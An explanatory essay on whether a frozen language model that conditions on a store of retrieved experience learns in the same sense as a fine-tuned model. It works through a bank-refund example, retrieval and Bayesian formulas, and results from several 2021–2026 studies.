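# Conditioning on retrieved experience and learning by parameter update: how they differ in a frozen language model

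## What a frozen model, a stored experience and a parameter update are

A large language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible continuation. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. A model is frozen when its parameters stay fixed, as they usually do once a company puts it to work. A frozen model can still respond differently to the same request from one day to the next, because the software around it can put other text before the request, including records of earlier work. Developers can also train the model further on those records, which changes its parameters.

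Most agents (language models that carry out tasks by using tools) run on frozen weights, as the Memento-Team's *Memento-Skills* (2026) points out. Yet their makers often describe them as learning from experience. Anthropic, for example, promises agents that "learn from every session" by keeping files (*Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*). Whether and in what sense such an agent learns affects how it will handle a task that its records do not cover.

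Not every deployed model stays frozen. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its Composer model on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Microsoft now sells both feedback loops around an agent and further training of some models on one platform.

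People who work on these systems hold three views of what counts as learning. The first is that learning must change the model itself. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) takes this view, as does *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the news site Transformer. The second is that a model is already learning when it adjusts to new information in its input. The third is that the learner is the model together with its store of records, which fits the mathematical setup of *Memento-Skills*.

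### The model as a function

Write θ for the parameters, x for the task, y for the output and c for the context, meaning everything in the input besides the task itself: instructions, documents, examples, old records. The model is then a function that gives p_θ(y | x, c), the probability of output y for that task and context. Models produce text in small pieces called tokens, and *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) sets out the standard formula, in which the probability of a whole text is a product with one factor per token:

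p_θ(y | x, c) = p_θ(y₁ | x, c) × p_θ(y₂ | x, c, y₁) × p_θ(y₃ | x, c, y₁, y₂) × …

The output distribution is the set of probabilities of all the possible outputs for one input. The software normally draws one output from it at random, so the same model can give different answers to identical input. One changed answer is therefore weak evidence that anything about the system has changed.

The division between x and c is a choice of notation, since the model receives a single string of tokens. *ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same notation but counts the history of the current conversation as part of x and keeps c for retrieved records. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) uses "frozen" for a system in which nothing carries over from one exchange to the next. Here the word describes only the model, and means that θ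 stays fixed even when the text around it changes.

The formula allows two ways to change the output distribution for a given task. Conditioning changes c and leaves θ unchanged. A parameter update replaces θ with new values, θ', computed from data.

Suppose a bank uses a language model as an agent to handle support requests, and a customer asks for an $800 refund. Bank policy requires a second form for any refund above $500, but the agent's input doesn't mention this rule. The agent files only the ordinary form and tells the customer that the money is on its way, and the back office then rejects the refund. The model had assigned a probability of 0.05 to the correct action, filing both forms. The bank wants that probability to be much higher next time.

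### Fine-tuning: from θ to θ'

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. Someone collects examples, each of them a task with the output the model should have produced, and a loss function measures how badly the present parameters do on them. Yang and colleagues use the common choice, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired action a, averaged over the examples:

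L(θ) = −E[log p_θ(a | x, c)]

The loss on the refund example is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. An optimiser computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is a small step size. After many repetitions, the parameters are θ'. If the new model gives a probability of 0.80 to filing both forms, the loss has dropped to about 0.22. The example is then no longer needed, and the bank can run the model as p_θ'(y | x) with no mention of refunds in the input.

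In the formula, c appears inside the loss. Yang and colleagues train with retrieved guidance in the prompt, so θ' might do well only when that guidance is present. To test this, they compare the scores of θ' without records and the original model with records on examples held out from training.

Many developers keep the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of additional weights that the software loads on top. This still counts as a parameter update, because the output now depends on new numbers computed from data, and Xu and colleagues also classify adapters this way. The training signal can also be a reward instead of a correct answer. Cursor's procedure uses reinforcement learning, in which the optimiser raises the probability of outputs that received a reward. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle that gathers billions of tokens of user interactions, turns the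 users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights and runs a set of tests before release.

### Stored experience: a store and a retriever

The other route needs two pieces of software outside the model. The store, M, is a collection of records that persists between calls, such as a database or a folder of files. The retriever, R(x, M), selects records for task x, for instance by matching keywords. *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (2024) defines a retrieval-augmented model as a retriever and a language model working together, where the language model computes its output from the original prompt and the retrieved text.

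Under that definition, the text need not come from experience. If the bank loads its policy manual into M and never changes it, the agent can retrieve text but has no record of past tasks, and the same request will retrieve the same pages in June as in January. Stored experience adds a write step. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) gives the simplest version, in which the system adds a record after each task of what the task was, what the agent did and how it turned out.

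M_{t+1} = M_t ∪ {(task, actions, outcome)}

The agent then answers its next task from p_θ(y | x, R(x, M_t)), where t is the number of tasks so far. Many systems also keep rules or summaries that a model has inferred from the raw records.

Retrievers sometimes return the wrong record. *Memento-Skills* accounts for this with an equation that treats the choice of record as random and averages the model's output distribution over the records that might be retrieved. Suppose the record about the second form raises the probability of the right action from 0.05 to 0.85. If the retriever finds that record 90% of the time and otherwise returns an irrelevant one that leaves the probability at 0.05, the agent takes the right action with probability 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.77. A better retriever would raise this probability without changing θ or the record. Some developers, including the Memento-Team,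 train the retriever, which updates the parameters of a program separate from the language model.

The closest real counterpart to the refund case is an experiment in *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026). Its agent handles 97 banking tasks with simulated customers, and a task succeeds if the bank's database ends up in the correct state. The agent can search about 700 policy documents throughout, and it has a store that starts empty. After each conversation, the same agent gets one more turn, in which it is told whether it succeeded and writes a lesson. Anything it tries to save during the conversation is discarded, to keep confident mistakes out of the store.

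The feedback determines what the lesson can contain. If the agent is told only that it failed, it may write no more than a warning, because it doesn't know what the right action was. In the refund case, the warning would be a record titled AVOID that says something like "when a customer wants a refund above $500, do not file the ordinary form alone". Even the $500 figure would have to come from something the agent had seen. If the feedback includes the correct sequence of actions, the agent writes a rule, such as "WHEN a customer asks for a refund above $500, THEN file the ordinary form and the second form". A checking program rejects the rule if it leaves out an important detail, such as the name of the form. Each record also includes a question that a future agent might ask, and the search matches mainly against that question.

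The agent also reads records through search. The software reminds it once to look but never inserts a record automatically, and the agent decides when to search and what search terms to use. The retriever R in this system therefore includes some of the frozen model's behaviour, and a good record can go unread because the model searched badly or not at all.

Tablan and colleagues ran every task four times. The open-weights model Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without a store. With a store, it succeeded in 10.3% when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and in 17.0% when it also received corrections after failures. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5 went from 24.8% without a store to 39.7% with corrections. Mistral Large's gain grew as the store accumulated experience. In the first round, when the store held little or nothing useful, the agent with corrections solved 9 tasks and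 the agent without a store solved 6, a difference that could be due to chance. By the fourth round, the agent with corrections solved 23, while the other had not improved. Only the store had changed between rounds. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, and because they repeated the same tasks, their result applies to recurring situations and does not show whether a store helps with new kinds of task.

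### The three cases side by side

An easier option than either of these is for a bank employee who knows the rule to type it into the input for the next large refund. This is a one-off prompt, which is text that a person supplies for a single call. The text doesn't come from the agent's experience, and the system doesn't keep it.

| | One-off prompt | Stored experience | Fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
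| Output distribution | p_θ(y ∣ x, c), with c chosen by hand | p_θ(y ∣ x, R(x, M_t)) | p_θ'(y ∣ x) |
| Where the refund rule sits | In the input of one call | In a record in M_t | Spread through the weights θ' |
| Who writes it | A member of staff | The agent, after the failed task | An optimiser, from training examples |
| When it acts | When someone pastes it in | When the retriever returns it | In every call to the new model |
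| After deletion of the text | Gone from the next call | Gone, except for traces in other records | Still there |

Within a single call, the first two columns describe the same operation. Whether the retriever returns the sentence about the second form or a member of staff types exactly that sentence in the same place, the model receives the same tokens in the same order and processes them with the same parameters, so p_θ(y | x, R(x, M_t)) and p_θ(y | x, c) are equal for every y. The method in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* works this way, placing the retrieved documents ahead of the text in the input and leaving θ unchanged. The position of the added text does matter. Tablan's agent receives its records as search results partway through a conversation, and putting the same words in the opening instructions would change the input and possibly the effect.

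The difference appears over a sequence of calls. On Monday the $800 refund fails and the agent writes a record of it. On Tuesday one customer wants $900 back and another wants a new card. For the refund, the retriever returns Monday's record, and the probability that the agent files both forms rises sharply. For the card, it returns nothing useful, and the agent behaves much as it did on Monday. Nobody at the bank chose what to retrieve on Tuesday. The input text depended on the task, through x, and on the agent's earlier experience, through M_t. A hand-written prompt depends on neither unless a person adapts it.

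Pacchiardi and colleagues write a system's output distribution in a general form, p(· | z, x), where x is the request and z is the system's internal state. This state may include stored records, earlier turns of the conversation and the weights themselves. When z changes with experience, the same request can have a different output distribution in a later session. With a fixed prompt and fixed weights, z is constant and the distribution depends only on x.

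A person can maintain a store by hand. If a supervisor reads each failed conversation and adds a line to the agent's standing instructions, those lines form a small store with a retriever that returns everything every time. They count as stored experience rather than a one-off prompt, even though a person typed them, because they came from the agent's failures and the system keeps them.

Fine-tuning takes effect without a retrieval step, so the bank has less control over which requests it affects. The weights that now make the second form more likely also handle requests for a new card, so training on refunds can change those answers too, for better or worse. With a store, the refund record affects a card request only if the retriever includes it.

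### What is left after deletion

If the bank deletes the refund record and the store holds nothing else on the subject, the retriever returns nothing and the agent goes back to p_θ(y | x, ∅), the distribution it had before the failure, with a 0.05 chance of filing both forms. Xu and colleagues base their argument on this reversion. Their invariant for such an agent is θ_t = θ_0, so however many records it has gathered, its abilities without them are the same as on the first day.

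A working system seldom stores only the one record. By Friday the agent may have handled six large refunds correctly with the rule in its context, and the store may hold all six conversations. A search could return any of them, and each shows the agent filing the second form. Wang and colleagues make this point about mistaken rules. Deleting one does not revise the conversations it influenced or remove later rules that the agent derived from it. To return the agent to its original state, the bank would have to find those as well, which it could do because they are all text. Anthropic's memory files, for example, come with a log of which session wrote what, and developers can roll them back to an earlier version.

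Deleting the training example after fine-tuning does not change θ', which no longer depends on the stored file. If the bank kept a copy of θ, it can restore it, but it will lose whatever else the training improved. Removing only the refund rule is harder, and according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), no one yet knows how to do that reliably.

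## Where learning has to happen: in the model alone, or in the model with its store

Suppose someone deletes an agent's records and the agent goes back to its old behaviour. On the model-only view, the agent never learned anything and only had notes to read. On the whole-system view, which counts the store as part of the learner, the agent learned and then forgot.

### The model-only view

Xu and colleagues describe an agent's use of its store as lookup rather than learning, because the model's parameters stay fixed (θ_t = θ_0). The agent starts its five-hundredth session with more in its store but the same parameters it had in its first.

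They compare the store to a diary. A person who has written a lesson in a diary benefits from it only when something prompts them to open the diary, while a person who has absorbed the lesson has it available everywhere. The bank's agent depends on its store in the same way. If a customer asks it to "reverse a charge" of $800, it may search for the wrong words and never find the refund rule.

The comparison suggests a test, which is to take the diary away and see what the person can still do. For an agent, this means withholding the store and measuring unassisted performance. Write U_t for the average unassisted score after t tasks:

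U_t = E[score(x, y)], with x drawn from the task distribution and y from p_θt(y | x, ∅)

By this criterion, the agent has learned if U_t is greater than U_0. If θ_t = θ_0, U_t and U_0 are the same expression, so they are equal whatever the store contains, and any difference in measured scores is due to chance. For a frozen model, the withheld-record criterion therefore works as a definition of learning. It can't provide evidence that frozen agents fail to learn, because that result follows from keeping θ fixed. The criterion can test for learning once training has changed θ, because the new model might or might not score higher than the original when tested without its records.

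Xu and colleagues prefer this definition because they think expertise is more than a large collection of cases. They cite a 1981 study by Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, in which novices grouped physics problems by surface features, such as the presence of an inclined plane, while experts grouped them by principle, such as conservation of energy. On their reading, the experts have reorganised what they know, and a longer list of solved problems would not have the same effect. They also draw on a neuroscience theory in which the hippocampus stores episodes quickly and the neocortex slowly absorbs the patterns in them, partly during sleep. Agents with a store have an equivalent of the fast storage but not of the slow learning.

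This supports their position only by analogy. No human novice can search thousands of written cases in a second before each decision, so studies of people can't show how much that ability would help a novice. A language model has also learned many general principles before it reads its first record, so "novice" may be the wrong word for it in many fields.

They think companies were right to ship retrieval, because people can inspect and reverse external records, and they would keep the store for recent facts. They want to add a regular training step that moves distilled experience from the store into the weights. They write that no deployed system has such a path, although Cursor's retraining of Composer on its users' reactions looks like one.

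In their abstract, Xu and colleagues also claim that a frozen model's ability to do tasks that combine known concepts in new ways has a ceiling, which neither a larger context nor better retrieval can raise. Their theorem assumes that the model still can't apply a rule reliably to new combinations after reading some examples of it. They expect this when the rule was rare or absent in the model's original training, as with a clinical protocol published afterwards or a company's private conventions. They say the gap disappears when the rule is a general one.

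That narrows the claim a good deal. The bank's rule is private but simple, and a model that reads "above $500, file the second form" can presumably apply it to $900 or $12,000, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Unlike the invariant, which holds without conditions, the theorem covers only rules that a model can't work out from the records it retrieves. How common those rules are depends on the model and the job.

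In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (October 2026) write that reasoning with a frozen language model and "transient context" is not itself continual learning, because it leaves no lasting change in the complete system. But they allow an agent to learn by changing "model parameters, memory, or other internal state", and they accept that an external memory of written reflections can carry information from one attempt to the next. Their criterion is whether new evidence can keep influencing behaviour when the agent needs it, which excludes a one-off prompt but allows a store.

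Meinert and colleagues set conditions that many stores would fail. They distinguish storage, the data a system keeps, from memory, the ability to use the right data at the right time, and they point out that having one doesn't establish the other. They also want explicit limits on storage and computation. An agent that keeps every conversation forever can avoid forgetting, but its storage grows without end.

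### The whole-system view

The whole-system view usually starts from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1997 definition, under which a program learns if its performance at a task improves with experience. The definition doesn't specify which part of the program has to change. A spam filter that adds each reported sender to a blocklist counts as learning if it then catches more spam, even though its code stays the same. Likewise, a model with its store has learned when A_t, the average assisted score measured with the store M_t available, is greater than A_0.

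The equation in *Memento-Skills* that averages over the records a retriever might return also treats the model and its store as one learner. In the notation used here, it is

π(y | x, M_t) = Σ_c μ(c | x, M_t) × p_θ(y | x, c)

where the sum runs over the records c in the store, μ is the probability that the retriever picks a given record, and π is the output distribution of the whole system. The store M_t has a time index and the parameters θ do not. So the system's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, can change from one task to the next while the model stays the same.

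The Memento-Team then expands the state of the system to include the contents of the store. Someone who logged only the customers' requests would see the same request lead to one form on Monday and two on Tuesday, and could not tell why. Someone who also logged the store's contents could explain the change. The expanded state, (x_t, M_t), has the Markov property, which means that, given the present state and the agent's choice, the earlier history adds nothing to a prediction of what comes next. Much of the standard theory of reinforcement learning depends on this property, so the Memento-Team can cite a proof that, under certain conditions, a training procedure for the retriever converges on the best possible way of choosing records.

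The same equation shows a limit on what retrieval can achieve. The value of π is a weighted average over the records, so it can't be higher than the value for the best record. If the best record about refunds raises the probability of filing both forms to 0.85, then a perfect retriever reaches 0.85, and the convergence proof doesn't guarantee anything higher. Further improvement requires a better record or a different model.

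The Memento-Team's system is designed to improve the records it stores, which are skills in the form of folders of instructions and code. After a failure, a language model identifies the skill most responsible and rewrites its files. The system can then test the new version automatically and restore the old one if the test fails. Compared with a static version, this raised test accuracy by 13.7 percentage points on GAIA (tasks for a general assistant) and 20.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). Skills carried over to new questions best when the library's subjects matched the benchmark's.

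In *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey the wider field by asking when a system's abilities change, how they change and where the new ability resides. Older research on continual learning nearly always placed new abilities in the parameters. The survey attributes this to the setting in which the field developed, and adds a second location, the "harness", which consists of the memory, skills and working rules around the model. To learn during use, a system has to write something back that affects its later behaviour. Spending longer on one question or comparing several draft answers may improve the answer, but it does not change the system.

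Hou and colleagues still don't fully support the whole-system view. They conclude that a harness does part of the job of continual learning without supplying the mechanism, partly because people do much of the updating. By that reasoning, when the bank's supervisor adds lines to the agent's instructions, the supervisor has done the learning. An agent that writes its own lessons comes closer to what they mean by continual learning. They also argue that skills collected for one project or framework are hard to move to another without loss, while ability in the weights moves more easily.

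A bolder position treats continual learning as a problem of building systems. On this view, a combined system with enough context, computation, memory and retrieval would be indistinguishable from one that learns continually. If that were true, someone who thinks learning has to happen in the model alone could not point to any difference in behaviour and would have to argue from the system's internals alone.

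### What the banking agent learned

By Mitchell's definition, the banking agent that Tablan and colleagues tested did learn. Over the four rounds, Mistral Large's success rate was 1.6 times its baseline with one-bit verdicts and 2.6 times with corrections. To save money, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5 only with corrections.

Without a store, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the 97 tasks. With a store, it solved 22 of those 84 at least once when the feedback included corrections, and 5 when the feedback was only verdicts. With verdicts alone, the agent had to find the right action itself, but it repeated its successes more reliably. It solved a task again in the next round 88% of the time with verdicts and 65% of the time with corrections. Of the 13 tasks the model could already solve at least once without a store, the agent still solved 11 with verdicts and 10 with corrections, losses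 small enough to be chance.

Tablan and colleagues also tested each model with the other's store. They froze each store built from corrections at the end of its run, and the other model could read it but not add to it. Mistral Large rose from 6.4% to 28.9% with Claude Sonnet 5's store. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral Large's store, so the stronger model gained from the weaker model's notes. Mistral gained more mainly because Sonnet's store had more to add. Sonnet had solved 49 tasks that Mistral never solved alone, while Mistral had solved only 7 that Sonnet never solved alone. On those tasks, each model succeeded in roughly 31% of attempts when reading the other's store.

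Mistral Large solved 28.9% of tasks with Sonnet's store, compared with an average of 17.0% while building its own. Part of that gap arises because the average includes the first round, when the store started empty. Mistral's fourth-round result, 23 of 97 tasks (23.7%), is the fairer comparison.

One objection is that an agent that sees every task four times may just be storing answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the records are rules about situations, that the simulated customer behaves a little differently each time, and that the stores also work for a second model. The variation between conversations is a reasonable defence, since the agent has to recognise that a rule applies. The transfer result is a weaker defence, because both models faced the same 97 tasks and a stored answer would help either of them. It does show that the records contain more than the first model's habits of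 expression, which earlier work had found can make another model perform worse.

The first round gives a better idea of how general the lessons were. The agent attempted every task once before repeating any, so by the last tasks of that round the store already held lessons from most of the others. If lessons about one task helped with the rest, first-round scores should have risen above the baseline, but they barely did. Mistral Large solved 9 tasks with corrections and 5 with verdicts, compared with 6 without a store, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 with corrections, compared with 22 without one. Tablan and colleagues suggest that each task in this benchmark depends on its own decisive rule.

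Under Mitchell's definition, whether the system learned depends on the task. It clearly improved at these 97 tasks by repeating them, but the experiment provides little evidence that it improved at banking support in general. Each condition ran only once, and the feedback was always correct, which a real bank could not guarantee.

When the stores are exchanged, Mistral Large reaches 28.9% with Sonnet's store, although it had no failures of its own to learn from. This makes it unclear whose experience it was. Someone with the model-only view can say that the competence was in the file all along, since it moved with the file. Someone with the whole-system view can answer that Mistral Large and Sonnet's store form a new system, which inherited experience instead of gaining it. Mitchell's definition doesn't settle the matter, because it assumes that the program that improves is the one that had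 the experience.

### Cases on the boundary

Many real systems are neither a plain store nor a fine-tuned model. The most useful question about them is which state persists after a task ends.

**Trained retrievers.** Text that looks similar to a request is not always useful for it, so the Memento-Team trains its retriever to choose records that lead to success. It uses practice requests written by a language model because there were too few real tasks. Training the retriever changes μ in the equation above but not p_θ, so Xu and colleagues still classify such systems as lookup. A better retriever finds better examples, but the same frozen model still has to interpret them.

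**Modules that guide a frozen model.** *Beyond Experience Retrieval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the store with SEAM, a second model with 0.6 billion parameters. SEAM reads a maths problem and writes an analysis, advice and a plan, which a larger frozen model reads before solving the problem. During training, SEAM writes several versions of its advice for each problem, the larger model tries the problem with each version, and an optimiser makes SEAM more likely to write the kind of advice that led to correct answers. Developers can continue the training after deployment, using advice that worked.

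For the larger model, this is ordinary conditioning, since the advice is more text in c, but SEAM's own parameters are updated. The invariant θ_t = θ_0 holds for the larger model and not for SEAM, so we can't use it to decide whether the system learned until we specify whose parameters θ stands for.

**Persistent adapters.** Adapters are a difficult case for the model-only view. Xu and colleagues count them as changes to the weights, but treat adapters that change during use as a borderline case. Unloading a separate adapter restores the original model exactly, just as emptying the store restores the original distribution p_θ(y | x, ∅), so being easy to undo can't be what makes a store a mere memo. Unlike a stored record, a loaded adapter takes part in the model's internal computation without any search and never appears as text in the input. Anyone who applies the withheld-record criterion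 still has to decide whether the adapter is part of the model or one of the things to withhold.

Hou and colleagues describe a related design, MemoryLLM, which keeps the main weights fixed but updates a pool of internal memory vectors as new text arrives. They count the pool as part of the parameters because it enters directly into the model's computation.

**Layers that update during use.** In test-time training, some of the model's weights change while it reads a long text, so that they store information from the earlier parts. Titans, which Meinert and colleagues discuss, contains a small network that works in a similar way. It changes more in response to surprising input and gradually discards outdated content. These updates last only if the software keeps the changed weights when the text ends, in which case the model has in effect been fine-tuned during use. If the software resets them,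 the update lasts no longer than a prompt would. So far Titans has been tested on finite tasks such as language modelling, and nobody has shown it working in an agent that keeps learning.

These cases vary in two respects, namely what form the change takes and how long it lasts.

| What changes | Gone when the task ends | Kept for later tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text outside the model | One-off prompt | Store of records |
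| Weights of a separate program | No example here | Trained retriever, SEAM |
| Numbers inside or attached to the language model | Layers that reset after each text | Fine-tuned weights, adapter, MemoryLLM's pool, layers that keep their changes |

On the whole-system view, everything in the right-hand column can be learning, provided that experience caused the change and performance improved, while on the model-only view only the bottom right-hand cell qualifies. Persistence alone can't justify that restriction, because a store persists too. Justifying it requires showing that changes to the model can do something the other arrangements can't.

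### Which disagreements evidence can settle

The two camps can agree on every number from the banking experiment. If someone had removed the store after the fourth round, the agent would have been the same as the baseline and performed like it. Whether to say that the agent learned depends on whether "the agent" means the model alone or the model with its store. This part of the dispute is about words, so no further experiment on that agent would settle it.

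The choice of words still matters in practice, because each wording leads people to measure something different. A bank that wants to know how its agent will treat customers next month needs the assisted score, but if it is considering changing suppliers and leaving the store behind, it needs the unassisted score.

Xu and colleagues propose a way to test their claims about what each arrangement can do. An agent works in some field for many sessions, meeting each concept only on its own, and then gets tasks that combine concepts in new ways. They predict that accuracy will rise with the number of sessions for an agent that truly learns, and stay flat for one that only retrieves. At the bank, one record might concern the second form for large refunds, and another might concern a manager's approval for business accounts. A customer then asks for an $800 refund to a business account. If the frozen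 model retrieves both records and takes both steps, it has handled a combination that no record covers. If that happens regularly, the prediction is wrong for this kind of rule.

Li and colleagues directly compared three ways of using experience from the same 5,000 maths problems. They used the problems to fill a store for Memento, an earlier retrieval system of the same family as Memento-Skills, to train the solving model itself by reinforcement learning, and to train SEAM. The solving model was Qwen3-4B. They then tested each system on other problem sets, including AIME24, a set of difficult competition problems, and MATH500, which is easier.

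| Where the experience went | AIME24 | MATH500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere (original model) | 0.407 | 0.784 |
| A store, with Memento | 0.463 | 0.811 |
| The solving model's own weights | 0.473 | 0.756 |
| SEAM's weights | 0.504 | 0.818 |

The store helped on problems that were not in the training set, so retrieved experience can do more than supply old answers. Xu and colleagues could reply that the records drew out mathematical skills the model already had, a case in which their theorem predicts no gap. Training the model's own weights helped slightly more than the store on the hard problems but made the model worse on the easier ones. Training did not cause that loss in the second solving model that Li and colleagues tried, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, whose MATH500 score rose from 0.734 to 0.795.

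The top scores are close. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so SEAM's lead over the trained model is about one problem. The comparison with Memento was not perfectly even, since Memento could also add to its store after each test problem, and Li and colleagues designed SEAM themselves. Training on experience did help, though. On AIME25, another competition set, the original model scored 0.380, an untrained SEAM writing advice in the same format scored 0.374, and the trained SEAM scored 0.460. All of that improvement came from changing SEAM's weights, while the model that solved the problems stayed frozen.

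## The case that conditioning is already learning

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the model that solved the maths problems stayed frozen, but it solved more of them when it had good advice to read. Someone who thinks conditioning is already learning would say that the model learned from the advice as it read, and that its fixed parameters are irrelevant.

Researchers call this kind of improvement in-context learning. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to any way a model uses its context to adapt its predictions and reduce its loss. Helpful conditioning is learning under that definition, but this won't persuade anyone who defines learning differently. Two other arguments are meant to hold without relying on that definition. One comes from probability theory, and the other from the algebra of the transformer, the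 design behind most current language models.

### The Bayesian argument

A Bayesian reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called the prior. When data arrive, the reasoner multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that it gave to those data, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The new probabilities are the posterior. To predict what comes next, the reasoner averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by the posterior:

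p(next | data) = Σ_h p(next | h) × p(h | data)

For an ideal Bayesian, learning is the same thing as conditioning. The prior and the predictions that each hypothesis makes stay fixed, and only the data being conditioned on change.

Suppose a coin has an unknown probability q of landing heads, and every value of q between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. Ten tosses give 7 heads. A coin with bias q produces that particular sequence with probability q⁷(1 − q)³, so the probability of heads on the next toss is

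∫ q × q⁷(1 − q)³ dq ÷ ∫ q⁷(1 − q)³ dq = 8/12,

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. In general the answer is (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2), which gives 1/2 before any tosses.

One person could reach 8/12 by writing down every toss and, for each prediction, starting from the uniform prior and working through the whole list. Another could store only two numbers, which both start at 1. The first goes up by one for each head, and the second by one for each tail. After ten tosses they are 8 and 4, which again gives 8/12. If the eleventh toss is heads, both people move to 9/13. They would give the same answer to any question about future tosses, so their answers wouldn't reveal which of them kept the list.

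A frozen model with a store is like the person who keeps the list of tosses. Its parameters supply the prior and the arithmetic, and its records supply the tosses. A fine-tuned model is more like the person who keeps only the updated belief. Both people make the same predictions about every future toss, so if the one with only the belief has learned something about the coin, it is hard to deny that the one with the list has too.

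The first person has to keep a list that grows with every toss, while the second needs only two numbers, even after a million tosses. But the list lets the first person answer questions that the second can't. If a friend admits to having swapped the coin after the sixth toss, the first person can cross out the first six results and re-estimate from the rest. The second person can't do this, because the totals mix results from both coins. If the list disappears, however, the first person's estimate returns to 1/2, which is the objection about persistence that Xu and colleagues raise.

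A stronger reply is that Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among hypotheses to which the prior gave some, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. A person might be certain that the coin came from a factory that makes only two kinds in equal numbers, one landing heads 50% of the time and the other 90%. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, this person puts the chance of another head at 0.63, close to the 0.67 from the uniform prior. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the person is almost certain that the coin is fair and predicts 0.50, while the uniform prior gives 0.70. More tosses will not help, because the person needs a different prior, and in a language model the prior is in θ.

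So the strength of the Bayesian argument depends on whether real models weigh evidence roughly as Bayes' rule requires and whether their training has given them a wide enough range of hypotheses.

### How Bayesian are language models?

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to interpret in-context learning as Bayesian inference, according to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023). One of its examples is a prompt containing the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". GPT-3 was not trained on lists like this one, but its training data included many biographies, in which a nationality often follows a name.

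Their explanation is that every training document has an underlying concept, such as the biography format, which governs which words tend to follow which. To predict the next word of a document well, a model must work out the concept from the words so far. A prompt full of examples exploits the same ability. If h stands for a concept, the model's output distribution is

p(y | x, c) = Σ_h p(y | x, c, h) × p(h | x, c),

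and each example in c shifts the second factor towards the right concept. If every example were twice as probable under the right concept as under a rival that began level with it, ten examples would make the odds 1,024 to 1.

Prompts differ from the ordinary documents a model is trained on, which complicates the mathematics. In a biography, for example, "Mahatma Gandhi" seldom follows "German". Xie and colleagues proved that the model's top answer still becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows, if each example gives more evidence about the concept than the unnatural transitions between examples obscure. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly and that this distribution includes the right concept.

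They tested the idea on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Small transformers trained on this text were more accurate when prompts contained more or longer examples. In one setting, with 64 examples in the prompt, a 12-layer transformer was right 81% of the time and a 16-layer one 85%, though both predicted the training text equally well. When the training text came from a single concept, extra examples made no difference. In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from concepts absent from the training text.

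That last failure counts against calling this learning, because it suggests that the examples only help the model find something it already had. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) summarises Xie's position as treating examples as "a form of Bayesian conditioning rather than true learning". The same equation can therefore support either side, depending on whether picking out the right concept counts as learning. The paper also cites conflicting experiments by others. In one, giving the examples random labels hardly reduced performance, which suggests that the model needed only to recognise the kind of task. In another, larger models picked up switched labels from the prompt, so they must have used the information in the examples.

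Whether the refund rule is a new concept to the model depends on how narrowly one defines a concept. The bank's particular form was certainly not in the model's training text, but instructions like "above this amount, also do that" must have appeared there many thousands of times.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether real language models weigh evidence in a Bayesian way. They used data whose order carries no information, such as coin tosses, for which a Bayesian's predictions must have what is known as the martingale property. In the coin example it means that imagining future tosses cannot change the forecast on average. The person who predicts heads with probability 8/12 expects to move up to 9/13 if the next toss is heads and down to 8/13 if it is tails. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, brings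 the person back to the starting point:

8/12 × 9/13 + 4/12 × 8/13 = 8/12

If a model's forecasts drift when it reads tosses it generated, it is treating its own guesses as evidence. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination. In their example, a drug company has results for 50 of a trial's 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the rest. A model without the martingale property could give different answers depending on which missing patient it filled in first.

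In the main coin experiment, each model saw 50 tosses and then generated more. Over the next 25 tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian with a uniform prior. GPT-4 was the main exception. Over 100 tosses, departures were more common. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian reference in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version in ordinary language about patients with or without a symptom and a disease.

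The researchers also checked whether the models became more certain at the right rate as they saw more tosses. Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 gained certainty too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few tosses. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral-7B came closer to the Bayesian rate. Falck and colleagues suggest that training to follow instructions may have made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less Bayesian than GPT-3.

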